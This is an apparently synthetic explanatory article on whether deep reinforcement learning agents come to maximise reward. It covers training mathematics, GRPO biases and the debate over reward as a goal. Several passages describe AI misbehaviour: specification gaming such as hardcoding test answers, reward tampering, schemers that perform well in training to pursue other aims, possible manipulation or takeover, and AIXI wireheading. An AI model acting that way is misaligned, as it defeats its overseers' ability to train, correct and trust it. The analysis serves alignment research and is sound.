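# Reward maximisation as a model of what deep reinforcement learning agents learn: its scope and limits

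## Three meanings of "reward maximisation"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that well-scored actions become more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games well, to control robots and to train language models.

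People in the field often describe a trained agent as a reward maximiser. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory page, describes the agent's goal as maximising its cumulative reward. It adds that people often use "policy" in place of "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence can describe a training algorithm, a pattern of behaviour or a goal inside the network, and evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

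### Once round the training loop

A robot might have the job of putting office trash in a bin. At each step, its camera produces an image, called the observation. A neural network, called the policy, uses the image to assign a probability to each available action (roll forward, turn, close the gripper or open it). The software draws one action from those probabilities, the motors carry it out, and the camera produces the next image. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The designers would assign a reward of 1 at the step when a piece of trash drops into the bin, and 0 at every other step.

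The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. The discounted return is the sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, trash that reaches the bin at step 4 yields a return of about 0.66, and trash that reaches it at step 10 yields about 0.35, so a quick robot scores better than a slow one. Many methods also train a value function, or critic, which is a network that estimates the return to expect from a given situation. The value is near 1 when the robot is holding a can over the bin, and much lower when it is in the far corner with an empty gripper.

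The algorithm then updates the network. Policy gradient methods, a large family of training methods, make sampled actions more likely when they score better than a baseline, usually the critic's estimate. Suppose that estimate of the expected return was 0.3, leaving discounting aside. If the episode ends with trash in the bin, the return is 0.7 above the estimate, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights to make the same actions more likely on similar images, whereas if the bin is empty, the return is 0.3 below the estimate and the actions become a little less likely. The loop then starts again with the slightly changed network.

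Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, trained a fleet of such robots to sort recyclables, compost and landfill in three office buildings. The reward was 1 when a robot moved a misplaced item to the correct bin and ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. Their best design sorted about 84% of misplaced objects in hard test scenes.

When training ends, the designers keep the policy's weights. They can switch off the reward function, and usually the critic too, and the robot will keep binning trash. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that in the usual set-up the network never receives the reward. On this account, training is more like a breeder keeping the dogs that happen to sit, without giving any of them biscuits. The familiar comparison to a dog that learns to sit for biscuits is wrong, because that dog receives the reward.

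That is true of the standard loop, but there are exceptions. A designer can feed the reward into the network as one more observation. A language model can read about reward and graders in its training text. Some methods also keep something other than a policy network after training. Herzog and colleagues kept the value function, and at every step their robot searches for the action with the highest estimated chance of success. While it works, the robot is maximising a learned estimate, which past rewards shaped and which can be wrong about a waste station unlike the ones in training.

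### Training, behaviour and goals

The claim about training is that it increases the reward the agent receives. To test this, one can run checkpoints (copies of the network saved at successive points in training) on the training tasks and plot the average return of each. If the claim is true, average return should rise from earlier checkpoints to later ones. This is the easiest of the three claims to test, and it holds at least roughly for most published systems.

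The claim about behaviour is that the trained policy acts as if it maximised reward. This means little unless we specify the range of situations, which may be only those in training or may include new ones. Within that range, the claim gains support when the policy takes the highest-return option it can carry out, and loses support when the policy competently does something else although it could have obtained more reward. A failure caused by lack of skill, such as a robot fumbling a wet bottle, is not evidence against the claim.

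The claim about goals is that the policy's goal is reward, or the approval of its grader, meaning whatever scores its output. If so, its actions should depend on what it believes earns reward. Evidence for the claim would be that changing the policy's beliefs about the grader, while keeping the task fixed, changes its actions, or that altering its internal representation of reward redirects them. Evidence against the claim would be that its actions stay the same even though it has really adopted the new beliefs.

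The trash robot can satisfy the first claim and fail the second. Suppose the bin in the training room always stands against a blue wall, and return rises steadily during training. Then the designers move the robot to a room where the bin stands opposite the blue wall, and the robot carries each can to the wall and drops it on the floor. Taking cans to the bin and taking them to the blue wall had earned the same reward in training, so training could not favour one over the other. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the general point that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. When an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in game-playing agents.

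Now suppose the designers vary the walls and the bins until the robot clears the floor of every room they try. In all those rooms it behaves as a reward maximiser would. Its network may still contain only rules of the kind Turner sketches, such as "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, grab". If so, nothing in the network represents reward, and the claim about goals is false even though the claim about behaviour is true.

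The claim about behaviour is true at least in those rooms. In Turner's version, a human delivers the reward by pressing a button whenever trash goes in the can. If that button were on the floor, a robot with only trash-handling rules would roll past it, and the claim about behaviour would also fail, because the robot would miss a richer source of reward. But a robot that bumped the button by accident early in training, and whose bumping the algorithm then reinforced, may press it all day and collect as much reward as possible. It still need not have any representation of reward. One test would be to cut the button's wire in front of the robot's camera. A robot acting from habit would keep pressing for a while, whereas one that pursued reward and understood what the wire did would stop.

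Conversely, a system could have reward as its goal and be poor at getting it, for instance because it is wrong about what its grader rewards.

### Why good training scores leave the goal open

Picture a robot that pursues reward, another that pursues clean floors, and another that is a bundle of habits fitted to the training rooms. Put each in a familiar littered room, with a grader that pays for binned trash and nothing else. All of them pick up the trash. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) generalises this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, so quite different motivations can do equally well. ("Motivation" in that essay is a way of predicting outputs from inputs, with no claim that the network contains a part shaped like a motive.)

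The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that grades outputs. Agents with three different motivations would earn the maximum reward. The first pursues reward for its own sake. The second, which the essay calls a schemer, has another long-term aim and treats doing well in training as a means to it. The third has what the essay calls a kludge, a patchwork of narrower drives such as passing tests and getting high scores from the reward model.

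Devotion to the task is not on that list because, if some of the tests are wrong, an agent that aims only at correct code loses points on them and training pushes against it. A flawed grader can therefore separate this agent from a reward-seeker during training, but not a reward-seeker from a patchwork of habits that fits the flaws. This pressure also does not determine which kind of agent remains at the end, because real training stops well short of the optimum. The essay notes that many current models probably finish training without having tried some of the hacks that would have increased their reward.

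So the evidence has to come from somewhere else. One option is to change the situation, by moving the bin or exposing the button. Another is to change the model's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewards, then compared what the copies did. This wouldn't work on the trash robot, which has no beliefs about graders to edit. A third option is to look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which steering the model Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader shifted its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than finding the representation alone, because a network may well represent things that play no part in its choices.

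The difference matters most after training. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to get reward in new and creative ways as they become available, so it might attempt manipulation or takeover. A patchwork tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to competently pursue strategies that nobody has seen before.

### What the phrase "reward hacking" blurs

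*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it may close its eyes, and if it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may make new ones to clean up.

Making messes is an example of specification gaming, which *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), citing Krakovna and colleagues, defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A language model also games its specification when it writes a program that returns the expected answers to the tests without computing anything. Herzog and colleagues had to prevent a possible case in robots that sort waste. If any item that landed in its proper bin had earned reward, a robot could have earned it by lifting a correctly sorted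 can and putting it back down, so they made the reward depend on where the item had come from.

Closing one's eyes is closer to reward tampering, at least if the robot's own camera feeds the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, and explicitly excludes gaming a reward function. An agent can tamper with the function, by rewriting the scoring code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives. The paper also argues that reinforcement learning agents will often have tampering as an instrumental goal, because it is a means to more reward. But it uses "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal, and whether a given trained network does so is disputed.

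Gaming and tampering are behaviours, and neither proves reward optimisation in the sense that worries people, which is choosing actions for the sake of the reward they bring. A model may hardcode test answers because its training text is full of quick fixes, or because it took "make the tests pass" literally. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models scored high on the visible reward and poorly on a hidden safety objective, without any training on the tasks. Reinforcement learning on other tasks may have contributed, but the reward in the tested tasks had never shaped the models. Editing the scoring code is more suggestive, though habit or a careless instruction could also lead to it. The absence of such editing doesn't rule out reward optimisation either, since a reward optimiser may have no access to the code.

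The literature uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) treats them as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that models learn during training, and uses "specification gaming" when a model exploits a flawed task description in deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting misspecified rewards, without specifying the motive. Reports that a model "reward hacks" usually describe specification gaming.

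### Reward optimisers and reward-seekers

Two definitions try to pin down the stronger idea, and they pick out different systems.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, the reward optimiser takes the reward without eating. The agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly or search for it. This definition applies the claim about behaviour to situations where the agent must choose between reward and the task, and the robot with the button-pressing habit could meet it.

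Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A model is more reward-seeking the more it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will reward. The button-presser doesn't meet this definition, and neither does the boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which learned to loop endlessly through targets for points and never finished the race. They exclude the boat because it had no awareness of its situation. Turner's definition is harder to apply to the boat. It did take points over finishing, but to establish that it reliably chooses reward, one would want to move the points elsewhere and see whether it followed.

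Conversely, a model can be a reward-seeker without reliably choosing reward. It may reason about its grader on coding tasks but never in ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues accept this and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs. A reward-seeker in their sense can also be mistaken about what the grader rewards, and so lose reward by trying to get it.

Their definition covers seeking grader approval both as an end in itself and as a means, for instance to avoid modification. Turner's narrower thesis is that trained agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". A model could score very high on reward-seeking without contradicting that thesis, if it wanted approval for the sake of something else. But Turner defines a reward optimiser only by its choices, and choices alone do not reveal whether it sought reward as an end or a means.

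## What the mathematics guarantees and what training code optimises

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The proofs cover small problems, in which the agent tries every option and the computer stores a separate number for each. Engineers train deep networks under other conditions, and their code often optimises a quantity other than expected return.

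### Algorithms that reach the best policy

The oldest proofs concern environments with a finite number of states (situations the agent can be in) and actions, where the agent can keep a table with one entry for each state and action pair. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with the correct table, Q*, acts optimally if it picks the action with the highest entry in each state.

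Value iteration computes Q* for a programmer who knows the rewards and the odds of moving from one state to another. It starts from any table and repeatedly replaces every entry:

new Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · (highest entry in the next state) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one round of replacement, because the rewards are the same for both and γ multiplies everything else. Replacement leaves Q* unchanged, so each round shrinks any other table's largest difference from Q* to at most γ times its previous size. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this result as a lemma. With γ at 0.9, a table that is wrong by up to 10 is wrong by at most about 0.05 after 50 rounds.

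Q-learning doesn't need to know how the environment works. After taking action a in state s, the agent moves that one entry a fraction α of the way towards r + γ · (highest entry in the state it has just reached). Watkins proposed this in his 1989 thesis and formalised it with Dayan in 1992, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the table converges to Q* with probability 1:

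- The problem is finite and discounted, and the rewards are bounded.
- The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes α add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The step sizes for each entry must sum to infinity, so that the entry can get from any starting value to the right one, and must eventually become small enough for the noise to average out. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that this condition implies infinitely many visits, since finitely many steps can't add up to infinity. The agent can learn the right table while exploring at random the whole time, but it behaves optimally only once it starts picking the action with the highest entry in each state.

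Policy gradient methods have a guarantee too. In the simplest version, the policy has one number, called a logit, for each state and action, and picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its logit (the softmax rule). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that following the exact gradient of expected return can converge to the global optimum in this case, even though expected return is not a concave function of the logits. The best policy always picks the same action in a given state, so the logits diverge to infinity and the learned policy approaches the best one without reaching it.

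Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that after t updates, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most a constant divided by t, provided that episodes have some chance of starting in every state. The constant is larger the lower the best action's probability falls during training, and it can be very large. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems where, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, the number of updates needed to converge grows as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in how far ahead the agent has to look.

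These theorems apply to any reward in the environment, whether or not the designers intended it. If a tabular Q-learner can press a button that gives more reward than binning trash, then under these conditions the button will end up with the higher value in its table. So in small environments with complete exploration, training provably produces reward-maximising behaviour.

### Which conditions deep networks break

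Complete exploration is the first condition that fails in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Any training run will sample only a tiny fraction of them, and Turner's argument that reward is not the learned goal relies partly on this.

Deep reinforcement learning also replaces the table with a neural network, which uses the same weights for every state, so an update meant for one camera image changes the outputs for others. In Q-learning, this breaks the argument about shrinking distances, because the target for each estimate includes the network's own estimate for the next state, and an update that raises one estimate may also raise its target. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes such a network as "chasing its own tail" and notes that the contraction property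 of the tabular case may no longer hold.

A learner's estimates can grow without limit when it uses a function approximator such as a neural network, builds its targets from its own estimates, and learns about one policy from data generated by another. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the theoretical result for nonlinear approximators to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997, and reports that much research afterwards kept to linear approximators, which have better guarantees.

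Training can still succeed without the guarantee. DQN, the deep Q-learning program DeepMind built for Atari games, has every part of the triad and learned to play many of the games well, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. For deep networks, we have to measure whether training raises return, and it often does.

Deep training also lacks exact gradients and unlimited updates. To see what that costs, one needs the formula for the gradient.

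### The policy gradient, and a lever worth ten times the task

Take an agent that makes one choice per episode. Its expected reward is J = Σ π(a)·R(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) its reward. The designers want to know how J changes with the network's weights θ. The rewards don't depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ R(a)·∇π(a) = Σ π(a)·R(a)·∇log π(a).

The second step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so REINFORCE, the original policy gradient algorithm, can estimate it by acting, recording the reward, and multiplying that reward by the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely.

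Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the extra term is b·Σ∇π(a) and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. The baseline only makes the estimate less noisy. For longer episodes, the program does the same at every step, replacing R with the return from that step onwards.

With softmax probabilities, the formula becomes very simple. The expected update to an action's logit is proportional to

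π(a) · (R(a) − mean reward).

Now suppose the agent can do its task (reward 1), idle (reward 0) or pull a lever (reward 10). It starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the task, 0.499999 for idling and 0.000001 for the lever, so the mean reward is about 0.5. The push on the task's logit is 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25, and the push on the lever's logit is 0.000001 × 9.5, or 0.0000095. Training therefore pushes towards the task about 26,000 times as hard as towards the lever, even though the lever's reward is ten times as large.

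By the time the agent picks the task 99% of the time, the lever's probability has dropped to about a fifth of its starting value, although its logit has gone up slightly. With exact gradients, the lever's probability eventually rises again, because once idling has almost disappeared, the mean reward is close to 1, so the task's reward is about average and only the lever's is clearly above it. By a rough calculation, this reversal takes about half a billion updates with a step size of 1.

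A real run estimates its gradients from the actions it samples, so the lever's 10 points don't appear in the data until the lever is pulled. At the starting probability, the chance of at least one pull in 100,000 episodes is about 10%, and it is lower once the lever's probability begins to fall. With a step size of 0.1, a single pull would multiply that probability by about 4, which still leaves it below five in a million.

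*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in one-choice problems like this one, sampled softmax gradient ascent reaches the best action with probability 1, for any constant step size, if no two actions have the same mean reward. Under these conditions the agent does find the lever, but the theorem guarantees this only in the limit of infinite time. In the paper's simulations, with four initially equally likely actions, all runs converged at the two smaller step sizes. At the two larger ones, one run in ten and three runs in ten were still far from the best action after a million steps.

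Other update rules lack even the guarantee in the limit. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied the natural policy gradient, which they describe as the prototype for the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO. It converges much faster than the ordinary policy gradient when gradients are exact, but with sampled actions it has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst, because each time an action is sampled it becomes more likely to be sampled again. Their proof assumes a single state and noise-free rewards.

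If the agent had started with a 0.1 probability of pulling the lever, it would probably have pulled it within the first couple of dozen episodes and soon done little else. The rewards are identical in the two cases, but what the agent learns also depends on what it tries early on. A statement such as "it will learn to pull the lever because the lever gives the most reward" leaves this out.

### Rewards that the code changes first

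Even when training samples widely, it may optimise a different quantity from the one people have in mind. For example, Atari game scores differ enormously in scale, so DeepMind's first paper on DQN, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The paper acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones. The better-known 2015 version of DQN, by Mnih and colleagues, clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has much the same effect.

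An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth a few points and a ghost up to 1,600, but both count as 1 after clipping. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained one agent with clipping and another with the true scores, using a method that rescales the network's targets as it learns. The clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the unclipped agent pursued ghosts and scored higher.

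The first agent played sensibly given the rewards its training algorithm received, which never included a reward of 1,600. The fact that it ignored a 1,600-point ghost is therefore not evidence against reward maximisation.

In the game Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher than the unclipped one. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to discounting. Both agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, and the mothership strategy gains points early but loses more later. An agent trained on the true score can therefore end with a lower true score than one trained on clipped rewards. The unclipped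 agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games.

Clipping often works because of how people design Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that gathering many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit many of these games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts that several later agents, including Agent57, dropped clipping and compressed the value estimates instead.

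### An update that is not the gradient of anything

Discounting causes a subtler mismatch. The discounted return weights a reward at step t by γᵗ, so its gradient also weights the update for the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ at 0.99, this factor is below 1% by step 500, so the agent would learn next to nothing from the later part of an episode. Programmers leave the factor out and give every step of the episode equal weight, though they still discount each reward by how long after an action it arrives.

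Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that this modified update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective.

Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode, both without reward. In the second state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the good action in each state, and let a separate parameter control each of them. The discounted return is γ·p₁·p₂. Write p₁′ and p₂′ for how fast each probability changes with its own parameter. The true gradient and the usual update are then:

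| | Push on the first parameter | Push on the second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | γ · p₁′ · p₂ | γ · p₁ · p₂′ |
| Usual update | γ · p₁′ · p₂ | p₁ · p₂′ |

The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function of two variables. So if the usual update were the gradient of such a function, its first component would change with the second parameter at the same rate as its second component changes with the first. These rates are γ·p₁′·p₂′ and p₁′·p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

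In this example the usual update does no harm, because both components are positive, as in the true gradient, and the agent learns the good actions. It does harm in a second example, where a single parameter controls the policy in every state and γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives −1. In the next state, A gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing A is best, both for the immediate reward at the start and for the total. But the usual update adds up the differences in immediate reward between A and B, which are +2 in the first state and −4 in the second, so it pushes the policy towards B at every step. The policy approaches the worst possible return by either measure, even when the updates are computed exactly.

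A γ of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. They also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library and found that all eight left out the factor. Only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to all eight, since several of the algorithms reuse old data or add other terms. An update can also raise an objective without being its gradient. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that the methods work well in practice and call the reason an open question.

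*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) later gave part of an answer. It treated the same update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return and showed that the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ, which is small when γ is close to 1. If 1 − γ shrinks during training at least as fast as the step size does, the usual guarantees for gradient ascent hold again. The mismatch disappears when γ is exactly 1, as in the usual formulation for language models, where the whole answer gets one undiscounted score.

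Two other common additions change the target. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions. In a one-choice problem, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus, so it still sometimes takes inferior actions. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that exact training with the bonus converges to such a policy, and does so faster than training without it. PPO limits how much an agent can learn from one batch of data. Once the probability of a well-scored action has risen by a set fraction, say 20%, above its value when the program collected the data, a further rise no longer increases the objective.

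### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually subtract a penalty from the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the objective as

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is typically the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability, averaged over the policy's own answers. β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

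The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward/β).

To see why, call this policy π* and let Z be the sum that normalises its probabilities. Substituting π* into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(policy ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals π*.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. One earns reward 1 and has a reference probability of 0.1, and the other earns 0 and has a reference probability of 0.9. With β at 0.5, their weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the optimal policy gives the rewarded answer only 45% of the time. A policy that always gave it would score 1 − 0.5 × log 10, or about −0.15, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.1. A perfectly trained model can therefore give the unrewarded answer more than half the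 time, and someone who knew only its reward function would predict its behaviour wrongly.

The result is sensitive to β. At a β of 0.1, the same model would give the rewarded answer 99.96% of the time. In the lever example, with the starting probabilities as the reference, the optimal policy pulls the lever about 1% of the time at a β of 1 and about 99% of the time at 0.5. The 99% figure describes the optimum, and sampled training would still have to sample a lever pull by chance before it could reach it.

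The penalty exists because a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that drifts too far may find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Liu and colleagues argue that this concern does not apply to RLVR, where a program checks the answer, and they set β to 0. This removes one gap between the training objective and expected reward, but the algorithm most often used for RLVR introduces others.

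### What GRPO climbs

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question. It computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward, as a baseline, from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If four are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

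Engineers tend to describe such rescaling as noise reduction. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that it changes the objective. They consider rewards that are either 1 or 0 and write p for the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. Several common algorithms then turn out to climb the average, over questions, of some increasing function of p. The function depends on the weights. In the idealised case of large groups, it looks like this, where the last three columns give the slope of the function, meaning how much a small gain in p is worth:

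| Algorithm | Function of p | Slope at p = 1% | Slope at p = 50% | Slope at p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training only on correct samples | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Only REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on expected reward. GRPO weights a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy about five times as heavily on a question the model almost always or almost never gets right as on one it gets right half the time.

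The choice among these functions makes no difference to the best policy when there is only one question, or when the model can learn to answer every question, because each function is highest at p = 1. It can matter when doing better on one question means doing worse on another. A model that answers two questions correctly 60% and 50% of the time has a higher average than a model at 99% and 9% (55% against 54%), but GRPO's objective ranks the second model higher, at 3.55 to 3.34. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to plain p, and they expect the best choice to vary with the task. Their formula for GRPO also leaves out PPO's clipping and any penalty, so it describes the core of the algorithm rather than a full training run.

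They also point out that, as with the lever, none of these algorithms can make progress if the model never samples a correct answer and the engineers can't supply one. Liu and colleagues checked for this before training by giving each base model eight tries per question. All the models produced enough correct answers to train on.

Liu and colleagues also found two biases in GRPO's formula. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. But a model's success rate on a question it nearly always fails is hard to change, and this offsets much of the extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 questions, each with its own single parameter. Questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% without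 the division.

The other bias arises because GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours long ones, since a 2,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 200-token answer gets. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. Neither preference is in the reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

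To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their version that omits both divisions. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, they levelled off, and wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different training method. Its models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than those trained only on correct ones, which is consistent with the explanation that the diluted penalty on wrong answers causes the extra length.

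Part of the growth in the length of such models' answers comes from a division in the code. Many researchers had read this growth as a sign of emerging reasoning ability, and some of it may be, since length also rose along with reward under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. By late 2026 the fix was routine advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends it when a model's answers keep getting longer but are not correct more often.

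Training can reinforce behaviour that gains a model no reward, which complicates the interpretation of trained models. Suppose a model rambles when it is wrong, although rambling gains it no reward. Training may have pushed towards rambling directly, which is a simpler explanation than the model having picked up a goal of its own or reward explaining little about it. It is worth checking what the update rule would have reinforced before treating a behaviour as evidence about a model's goals.

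### Situations that training never samples

For environments with many states, Mei, Xiao and colleagues give the full version of the formula used for the lever. The expected update to the logit of action a in state s is proportional to

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and d(s) is how often the policy visits the state, with later visits discounted. The formula tells us in which direction training pushes, and how hard, in the situations that the agent reaches. For a given algorithm one can add the corrections for clipping, penalties and length, and the prediction gets better.

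If the agent never visits a state, d(s) is 0. In a table, the logits for that state keep their initial values. In a network, they change because updates from other states alter the shared weights, but no reward from the unvisited state contributes to the change. When the designers of the trash robot move the bin away from the blue wall, the robot's behaviour depends on how its network generalises, which the convergence theorems don't cover.

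The convergence theorems are about values in a table or probabilities of actions, not goals. A softmax table that has converged on the best policy consists of one number for each state-action pair. It maximises return in its environment, but it doesn't represent reward, a grader or a goal.

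## Arguments over whether trained agents will want reward

The convergence theorems don't show what a trained agent wants, so people who expect it to want reward have had to argue for that separately. Some start from what intelligence is for, some from how an ideal agent would behave, and some from what training selects. Since 2022 much of the debate has centred on *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay in which Turner argues that agents trained with policy gradients will mostly come to want things other than reward.

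### What "Reward is enough" claims

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. On this view, perception, memory and social intelligence don't each need a separate theory. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

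This is a claim about the problem an agent faces, and Silver and colleagues call it agnostic about the nature of the agent. Their added conjecture about learning is that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they note that learning can fail in some constructed environments. Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned new openings, surprising shapes and how to play safe when ahead.

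None of this requires an agent that wants reward. An agent that wanted pebbles for their own sake would collect just as many. The paper tends to treat reward as identical to what it measures. Its kitchen robot maximises "cleanliness", which, according to a footnote, a human might judge by occasional inspection. A robot that wanted a clean kitchen would clean all week, while one that wanted the reward might clean only just before an inspection. Its list of ways to get more pebble points also leaves out tampering with the counter.

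### AIXI and the card in front of the camera

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, wants reward because Hutter defined it to maximise reward. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture.

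Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and then "wirehead" (feed itself reward directly) unless its reward were something like a constant. But Turner denies that AIXI is the limit of any real training process. AIXI is useful to work out what would follow if an agent wanted reward, but it is not evidence that training produces such an agent.

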